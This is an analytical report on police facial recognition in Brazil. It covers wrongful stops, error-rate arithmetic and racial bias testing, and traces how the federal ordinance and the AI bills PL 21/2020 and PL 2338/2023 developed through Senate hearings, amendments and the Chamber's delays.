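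Public spending is harder to count. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), the Public Defender's survey found at least R$160 million in spending, based on answers from 23 of the 27 states. Transparência Brasil gives R$600 million for Bahia alone, and Moreira gives R$665 million for Bahia in 2021, so these figures can't all refer to the same kind of spending.

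### Wrongful stops

In April 2024, police in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos from the crowd at the state football final because cameras had matched him to a fugitive. They questioned him in a separate room before admitting the mistake. It was Sergipe's second such error, and the governor suspended the system. The state later told Tajra about the system's eight arrests but did not mention the two mistakes.

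Moreira's guide describes earlier cases. In Salvador in 2020, a policeman put a gun to the head of a disabled 25-year-old man, whose mother then took his identity card from his pocket to prove who he was. In Rio in 2019, cameras wrongly matched a woman sitting on a pavement to a convicted killer. The list was also out of date, because the killer was already in prison. José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer from Piauí, spent three days in custody after police in the Federal District, far from his home, identified him as a card fraudster. *Digitalizing racial terror in Salvador/Brazil* (Monteiro, 2024) reports that police in Salvador held a Black man for 26 days in 2023 after a false match.

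Everyone on Moreira's list is Black, brown or otherwise non-white. A campaign chose the cases, so they can't establish how errors are distributed by race. They do show that a human check is of little use if it happens after the stop. In the Salvador case, the officer compared the faces properly only after he had drawn his gun.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The two sides often quote error figures that measure different things. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people, and the system catches 90 of those. It also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the other faces, or about 1,000. A vendor could truthfully say that the system clears 99.9% of innocent people, but only 90 of about 1,090 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms, and 90 of about 190 alerts, or about 47%, are correct.

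The campaign's letter mentions British police whose facial recognition alerts were wrong 98% of the time. That share can be high even when the vendor's figure, the rate of false alarms per face scanned, is low. The vendor's figure matters more to an innocent person in the crowd, but an officer deciding whether to draw a gun needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

Brazilian figures on the accuracy of police facial recognition are few and old. Moreira reports that 7 of the 11 people detained through facial recognition in a 2019 operation at Rio's Maracanã stadium had been misidentified. The guide also reports that only 3.6% of 903 alerts in Bahia that year led to arrest warrants, and treats this as a sign of failure. But a correct alert can produce no result if officers never reach the person, so the other 96.4% were not necessarily all false matches.

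If the same crowd is split into two equal groups with false alarm rates of 0.05% and 0.15%, about 250 false alarms fall on the first group and 750 on the second. The overall rate is still 0.1%, so a police force that publishes only that figure would hide a threefold difference.

A human check can reduce false alarms as much as better software can. If an officer compares the two pictures before police act and rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, the 1,000 false alarms fall to 100 and nearly half of the remaining alerts are correct. This depends on the officer having the time and the instructions to reject the software's matches. An investigation by the news agency Pública, carried by Brasil de Fato, found that the civil and military police in Rio each use their own software, with very flexible protocols and no systematic outside control.

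Each facial recognition product has to be tested for racial bias at each setting. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software that British police use to search their national image database. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The British government responded that it had bought a new algorithm, which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

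These tests used stored pictures, not live cameras, and Brazilian police may not use either product. Still, the results are evidence against both the claim that the problem went away after 2018 and the claim that it can't be fixed. In the 2026 test at Unicamp, three architectures failed on the same faces, which suggests that changing supplier won't always be enough. Brazil's states could settle the question for their own systems by publishing error rates by race, one of the few measures that both the campaign and the regulators want.

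### If errors became rare and equal

If the tests came out well everywhere, Silva's objection about unequal errors would no longer hold, and most of the wrongful stops would end. A little of the inequality would remain, because equal error rates don't produce equal numbers of errors. If police put the cameras where 80% of passers-by are Black, about 80 of every 100 false alarms would still fall on Black people.

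Better software would weaken the objection about money by lowering the cost of each arrest, which in Bahia is about R$390,000 (R$600 million divided by 1,547 arrests). That figure is very rough, since the two totals cover different periods and the cameras may have other uses. But better software might not make anyone safer. Nunes cites a study of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's programme, which costs about R$10 million a month. The study compared changes in crime with and without the cameras (a difference-in-differences method) and found no significant effect. Thallita Lima, also of CESeC, said the same of Salvador and Rio in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. A study can miss a small effect, and catching a fugitive may be worth something even if the crime rate doesn't change. But governments sold these systems as crime control, so they bear the burden of proving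 that the systems reduce crime.

Silva's objection about the penal system would still apply if the cameras were accurate, and in a sense it would be stronger. Accurate cameras help police serve warrants faster, whoever the warrants are against. Nunes told Tajra that most people in the national warrant database are Black, so a flawless system would mostly find Black people. A supporter of regulated use can reply that this is a complaint about drug law and judges. A ban would not cancel any warrants, and some murderers would remain at large. Restricting the list to people wanted for serious violent crimes could partly address both concerns. It would prevent many of the drug arrests that trouble Nunes, but the cameras would still surveil everyone else.

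The surveillance objection would hold even if facial recognition were perfectly accurate. It would also apply in a country with no racism, though Silva would add that in Brazil the state is most likely to use such power against Black people. The argument about the carceral imagination doesn't depend on inaccuracy either, but it explains why governments choose cameras and doesn't by itself show that the choice is wrong.

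The main question is whether Brazil's police should use facial recognition to enforce the warrants they hold, even if the technology made no errors. Someone who thinks those warrants are mostly fair will want the errors fixed. Silva thinks that the penal system itself is racist and that fixing the errors would leave the main harm in place.

### The rules so far

Brazil's general data protection law leaves public security to a separate law, which Congress has never passed. The federal government filled part of the gap with Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 961, de 24 de junho de 2025* (2025), an ordinance on the technology that police use in investigations and intelligence. It bans real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, with five exceptions:

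- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, if other evidence is unavailable and the offence is not a minor one
- searches for crime victims or missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or physical safety
- suspects caught in the act of a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years
- the recapture of escaped defendants or prisoners
- the serving of arrest warrants and of court orders that keep someone away from certain places

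The last exception covers nearly everything Brazilian police do with live cameras. It sets no minimum for the seriousness of the crime, and its wording would include warrants for unpaid child support. Officers must review the software's result if there is a risk to fundamental rights, but the ordinance doesn't require them to do so before stopping someone.

The ordinance has two other gaps. The ban covers only real-time identification. To search stored images, such as by comparing footage with a database after a crime, police need only a formal justification and a prior study of the negative effects. The ordinance also binds federal forces, but it binds states and cities only when they use money from the federal security or prison funds, so a state that pays for its own cameras appears to be exempt from the prohibitions. *A Portaria MJSP 961/2025 e os limites constitucionais ao uso da inteligência*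 (2025) examines how far the prohibitions reach beyond federal forces and the states and cities that use those funds.

The human rights council took a position between the ordinance and the campaign. In a resolution approved unanimously in November 2025, it recommends that before using live facial recognition, police demonstrate scientifically that it works and test it for bias, preferably through an independent body. The council also says that a match alone should never justify an arrest or any other coercive measure, and that police should suspend the system if impact reports find systematic discrimination, until they have corrected it. On the evidence above, few Brazilian systems could meet this standard today. The council also assumes that bias can be corrected, which the campaign denies. It can refer violations to prosecutors, but it notes that the data protection authority doesn't fine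 public bodies.

In the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, a bill by Rodrigo Gambale of São Paulo would instead expressly authorise the cameras. The amended text of PL 1828/23 permits them in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). The text prohibits "mass surveillance" and requires human intervention. A search for a missing person would need a time limit and a formal request from a relative or an authority. A camera that scans every passenger on a platform seems hard to distinguish from mass surveillance, and a court would probably have to decide whether it qualifies. The bill was on the agenda for the week of 14 July 2026, but no report of a vote has been found.

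## Brazil's AI bills: what Silva asked for and what Congress wrote

Congress has been working since 2019 on a general AI law that would cover police cameras among other subjects. In September 2021 the Chamber approved PL 21/2020 (*projeto de lei*, or bill), by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, the first of the AI bills to pass either house. It consisted mostly of principles. Developers were supposed to reduce the chance of discriminatory use, but the bill did not ban any particular system. Anyone harmed by AI would normally have had to prove that somebody was at fault.

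At a hearing on 31 October 2023, Silva told senators that principles were not enough, because scientists and journalists had already recorded so many harms (transcript in Senado Federal, *13ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). He didn't name PL 21/2020, but the objection fits it well, because a company could have agreed with every principle in the bill and still sold software that mistook a thermometer for a gun.

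At the same hearing, Rony Vainzof, a director of the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, argued for a less detailed law. He pointed to Brazil's 2014 internet law, which relies on principles because a technology is harder to regulate than a right. He said that European legislators were close to finishing their AI Act when generative AI arrived, and that they then had to reopen the discussion for about six months. That is a real drawback of detailed rules, but a small one for a law that should last many years.

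### The jurists' commission and indirect discrimination

The Senate wanted a fuller law, so in 2022 it appointed a commission of 18 jurists, chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice. Their draft became PL 2338/2023 when Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it.

Silva has complained that the commission had no Black member. The membership list can't confirm or refute this because it doesn't record race, which Brazilians declare for themselves. Black jurists did contribute from outside the commission. In his slides for the 2023 hearing, Silva lists written submissions from Juristas Negras (Black women jurists), Mulheres na Privacidade (women in privacy) and IRIS, an internet research institute. But submitting text gives a group less influence than membership, since the members decide what to do with the submissions.

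He also says that outside experts had to press for the term "indirect discrimination", which occurs when a rule or system that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The term matters for software such as COMPAS, the American risk score, which has no question about race. A law against deliberate discrimination would probably not cover it.

*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) contains the wording the experts wanted. Article 4 defines indirect discrimination, and Article 12 prohibits it, covering disproportionate effects by race, color, class and other characteristics even where the criteria are "apparently neutral".

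It is harder to say whether the commission needed the pressure. The bill defines discrimination in almost the same words as the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil and which Silva cited to the senators. Jurists drafting a clause on discrimination in 2022 could have found that definition without help, but they could also have missed it if none of them worked on racial discrimination, which is a good reason to care who sits on such a commission. The list of submissions shows that outsiders wrote to the commission, but not that its members resisted them.

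Article 12 also makes an exception for different treatment whose aims or reasons are demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate in light of the right to equality. A police force would argue that catching fugitives is a legitimate aim, and a judge would have to weigh that against the harm. The article would have given people a way to challenge biased systems, but it did not include the ban on facial recognition that Silva wanted.

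### Silva before the Senate committee

The hearing was one of ten that the CTIA, the Senate's temporary committee on AI, held in 2023. Silva spoke by video for ten minutes. He introduced himself as "a great enthusiast" of AI who had used computer vision in the private sector, for marketing and for managing files. He urged caution about other uses, above all in criminal justice.

Silva praised the bill, which sorts AI uses by risk, as the European Union does. It prohibits uses with excessive risk and allows high-risk uses under extra duties. It also gives people affected by a system the right to ask for an explanation, contest a decision and request human review. Silva called the bill's advances "inestimable" and wanted to keep this combination of risk rules and individual rights. In his slides, he proposed some additions, such as better information for the people affected and disclosure of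 energy use and of the workers who train the models. For detailed amendments, he referred the senators to a technical note that Coalizão Direitos na Rede had published that August. He had taken no part in writing the committee's text, and he presented his praise as a personal view, separate from the coalition's note.

Other witnesses had told the committee that Brazil shouldn't copy Europe, because Brazil was more complex and had different interests. Silva agreed that Brazil was different but argued that its law should therefore be stricter, because it has more poverty, inequality and police violence, and weaker protection in its courts. This is a good argument about policing, where a false match does more damage if the officer is more likely to draw a gun. It is weaker for software that helps a doctor in a town with too few doctors, because a poor country may lose more by waiting. Silva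 partly allowed for this by asking for public investment in AI as well as regulation.

Silva made two demands about procedure. The first was that anyone deploying a high-risk system on a large scale should first show that it won't violate rights and that they can control the harm. Under the 2023 bill, the supplier classifies its own system before selling it, and the authority can correct the classification afterwards. Silva's second demand was that an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the possible harm and the measures against it, should examine a system's purpose and the people it affects as well as its inputs and outputs. In his slides, he cites a UN report that goes further by recommending that public authorities let marginalised racial groups help design the systems.

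Silva's other request was about the supervisory body. He wanted representatives of vulnerable groups to share in its decisions, alongside academics and trade unions, and he wanted it to control its own budget. The Senate later gave the coordinating role to the data protection authority, which would work with existing regulators such as those for health and telecommunications. Marcos Pontes, the senator who chaired the hearing, had worried that a new agency might clash with them.

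### What the other speakers answered

Nobody at the hearing argued directly against a ban on facial recognition. Roberta Pimentel, who heads data protection at the military prosecutors' office, came closest. She said criminals would build AI without obeying any law, so legislation must not obstruct investigators. She considered the bill's clauses on predicting crime important for their work, but wanted a working group to study them because Brazil's National Council of Justice had its own rules on predictive analysis.

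Carlos Sobral, a federal police officer who coordinated intelligence at the National Public Security Secretariat, made a similar case. He said that the state needs AI to fight organized crime, with audits and a record of each use, and that a person always makes the final decision. His best example was child sexual abuse material, where software filters millions of images before people look at them. He agreed with Silva that a system trained on the average behavior of a racist society would be biased.

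Sobral said, though, that facial recognition did not yet have "a large record of usefulness", even though Bahia's police had been making arrests with it for more than four years. The remark is revealing because a security official would have good reason to mention any success, but he made it in closing and was speaking about biometrics in general.

Vainzof supported risk-based rules but didn't want the law to fix the list of risky uses. He wanted the sectors that use AI to judge the risk themselves, within legal criteria, and write codes of conduct that a regulator could approve. As an example of the problem with a fixed list, Pontes said that software that helps a doctor detect breast cancer lowers the risk to the patient, while software that performs surgery raises it. The 2023 bill did list diagnostic aids as high risk, so his objection applied to it. But Vainzof also cited a survey of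 more than 1,600 companies in which 56% named inaccuracy as a risk of AI and only 32% were working to reduce it, which weakens the case for leaving the judgment to companies.

### Six proposed prohibitions

In his spoken remarks, Silva called for prohibiting only facial recognition in public space. His slides list six uses to prohibit under the heading "unacceptable risk", which the bill calls "excessive risk".

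| Silva's proposed prohibition | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Text the Senate passed, 10 December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial recognition and other biometric identification in public space or at scale | Continuous police use only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, in three cases; other biometric identification is high risk | Prohibited in real time in public space, with broad exceptions |
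| Emotion recognition, physiognomy and phrenology (reading character from the face or skull) | No ban; people must be told about emotion recognition | No general ban; biometric emotion recognition is high risk |
| Predictive policing and "hot spotting" (sending police where software expects crime) | High risk | Prohibits predicting crime from a person's or group's traits or past behavior; no clear ban on forecasts about places |
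| Psychometric manipulation and behavioral models for marketing | Prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups where they lead to harmful behavior; ordinary marketing remains legal | Much the same |
| Prices and other discrimination in services based on emotional state | No specific ban; Article 12 might apply | No specific ban |
| Tracking workers and predicting their behavior | High risk | High risk where used to hire, assess or dismiss workers |

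The Chamber, which has had the bill since March 2025, has no published text of its own to add to the table.

Silva got most of one prohibition, on predicting who will commit a crime. On biometrics the Senate's text looks closer to his position than it is. It has four groups of exceptions:

- a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior, reasoned authorisation, if there are reasonable signs that the person took part in the offence, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one
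- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety
- a person caught committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
- the recapture of escaped defendants, and the serving of arrest warrants and of restrictive measures that a court has ordered

The Justice Ministry's 2025 ordinance uses nearly the same list of exceptions. The last one alone would allow police in Bahia to keep scanning crowds for people with outstanding warrants.

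They would have had to stop under Article 15 of the bill as Pacheco introduced it. The article allowed continuous identification in public only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual prosecution. The permitted cases were crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. Brazil had no such federal law, so the article would have worked as a moratorium until Congress wrote one. It also required that law to make an official review each match before taking any action against the person. A later version, quoted in slides on file at the Senado Federal, keeps the review but drops the words requiring it to come before any action. Those words would have mattered in Salvador, where the officer drew his gun before he compared the faces.

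The Senate's later text is wider in one way, because its prohibition mentions public space in general, while the 2023 article covered only public security. The same slides include the question of whether it would reach shopping centres, banks, schools, football stadiums and drones over private farms. The question is reasonable, because the exceptions are written for police and courts, and a shop that scans its customers would have trouble using any of them.

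Silva wanted Brazil to be stricter than Europe, but it has not become so. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets police use live facial recognition to find suspects only for listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and generally requires prior authorisation. The exception for warrants in the Senate's text has no sentence threshold. The EU act also prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons.

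### Liability and the cost of compliance

Silva favors strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. The consumer group Idec (2024) wanted this for every AI system, with everyone in the supply chain jointly responsible, because companies know far more about their systems than the people harmed. This fits Silva's argument about opacity, since people who can't see how a program judged them could rarely prove carelessness.

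Companies raise the serious objection that a developer can test a program carefully and still have to pay because a customer misused it. A large company can insure against that, but a start-up may decide not to sell at all, in which case the rule protects the foreign companies whose power Silva criticizes. Impact assessments have a similar problem, since much of their cost is the same for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand.

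The usual answer is to vary the duties. CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, supports simpler rules for small companies, start-ups and research institutions, including those that work on high-risk AI. Simpler rules reduce paperwork, but a small company can still do a lot of damage. In Goiás, according to Transparência Brasil, several newly opened companies with no evident expertise won facial recognition contracts worth millions. A rule based on the number of people a system affects would cover these companies and fit Silva's emphasis on scale.

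The 2023 bill imposed strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For other systems, it presumed the company was at fault unless the company proved otherwise. The Senate removed these rules and left liability to the Civil Code and consumer law. Under the Senate's version, judges should consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, among other factors.

This change matters less than the debate over it suggests, because Brazilian consumer law already makes suppliers strictly liable in most cases and the constitution makes the state liable for harm its agents cause. If police wrongly detain a man after a false match, for example, he can already claim compensation without proving negligence. People who are neither customers of the company nor victims of the state lose more, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

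### Did lobbying dilute the bill?

Silva says lobbying weakened the bill, and several changes support his claim. Besides changing the rules on liability and police cameras, the Senate committee removed credit scoring from the high-risk list. The 2023 bill had included it, and by May 2024 Idec was asking for its return. That month Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies asked the committee to restore part of the original list. They also called the committee's rules on autonomous weapons "surprisingly permissive".

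Some proposals would have narrowed the bill much more. An amendment on file at the Senado Federal would have exempted any system that didn't determine the outcome on its own. That would have exempted COMPAS, because a judge always makes the final decision after reading its score. It would also have exempted almost any other system where a person makes the final decision, however rarely that person disagreed with the system.

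Industry had access to the committee. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill, the committee held an extra hearing on self-regulation in September 2024. The speakers were a private lawyer and people from a Washington technology trade group, a Washington policy centre, Brazil's National Confederation of Industry and a Rio technology institute. No anti-racist organisation was listed. But one would expect industry to speak at a hearing on self-regulation, and the committee had heard about 80 people the year before, including Silva.

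The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rewrote his text in July, in November and twice in the first week of December. He accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part. In December he dropped social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, as opposition senators had demanded. The 2023 bill had not included these systems, so the change removed a later improvement.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The 2023 bill had no rule on autonomous weapons, but Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the Senate prohibited them. Crime prediction based on personal traits moved from high risk to prohibited, and emotion recognition became high risk. High-risk systems still need an impact assessment.

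The bill became weaker where banks, technology companies or the police had most to lose, and stronger in some places where fewer of them objected. One would expect this pattern from lobbying, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The official record doesn't include Gomes's reasons for accepting each one, and senators who want to look tough on crime have their own reason to keep the cameras. The police and state governments probably had more influence than the technology industry on the biometrics change, which is the one Silva cares about most.

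### After the Senate vote

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded against it, and shelved PL 21/2020 the same day. Silva had spent years lobbying legislators. As part of that work, he introduced a set of recommendations on AI and racial discrimination in 2024 with Fernanda Rodrigues, another witness before the CTIA. By 2025 he was less hopeful about lobbying. In the interview that year in which he called his own book "very mild", he suggested that the situation might need more radical responses.

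The bill's history gives him some reason for this. He put his main request to the senators himself, and the text then moved from a near-moratorium on police cameras to a list of exceptions that would legalise them. Still, the Senate adopted another ban he had asked for, on predicting who will commit crimes, and no protest or boycott in Brazil has achieved anything comparable. His allies haven't given up on Congress either. In August, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argued that the exceptions made the ban ineffective and left permitted uses in a "normative limbo", with no stated level of risk and no rules to govern them. It asked the deputies for a complete ban in public security.

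The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wants looser rules. In late 2025 he called the Senate's text "too restrictive" on facial recognition, according to Transparência Brasil. His report was still unfinished the following June, when O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate before any vote. Motta's caution makes sense because an amended bill returns to the Senate, which can reject the deputies' changes.

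In July the deputies postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The deputies do not appear to have voted on it by early December. The bill that the Chamber passed at the start of that month is a separate measure on competition between digital platforms, described in Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026).

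PL 2338/2023 should survive the change of legislature in February 2027, since the Chamber's rules don't shelve bills that came from the Senate. The separate bill on police cameras has moved faster. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei nº 1828/2023* records that the bill reached the Senate from the Chamber on 1 September 2026, so senators may have to decide on facial recognition before the deputies finish considering the general AI bill.
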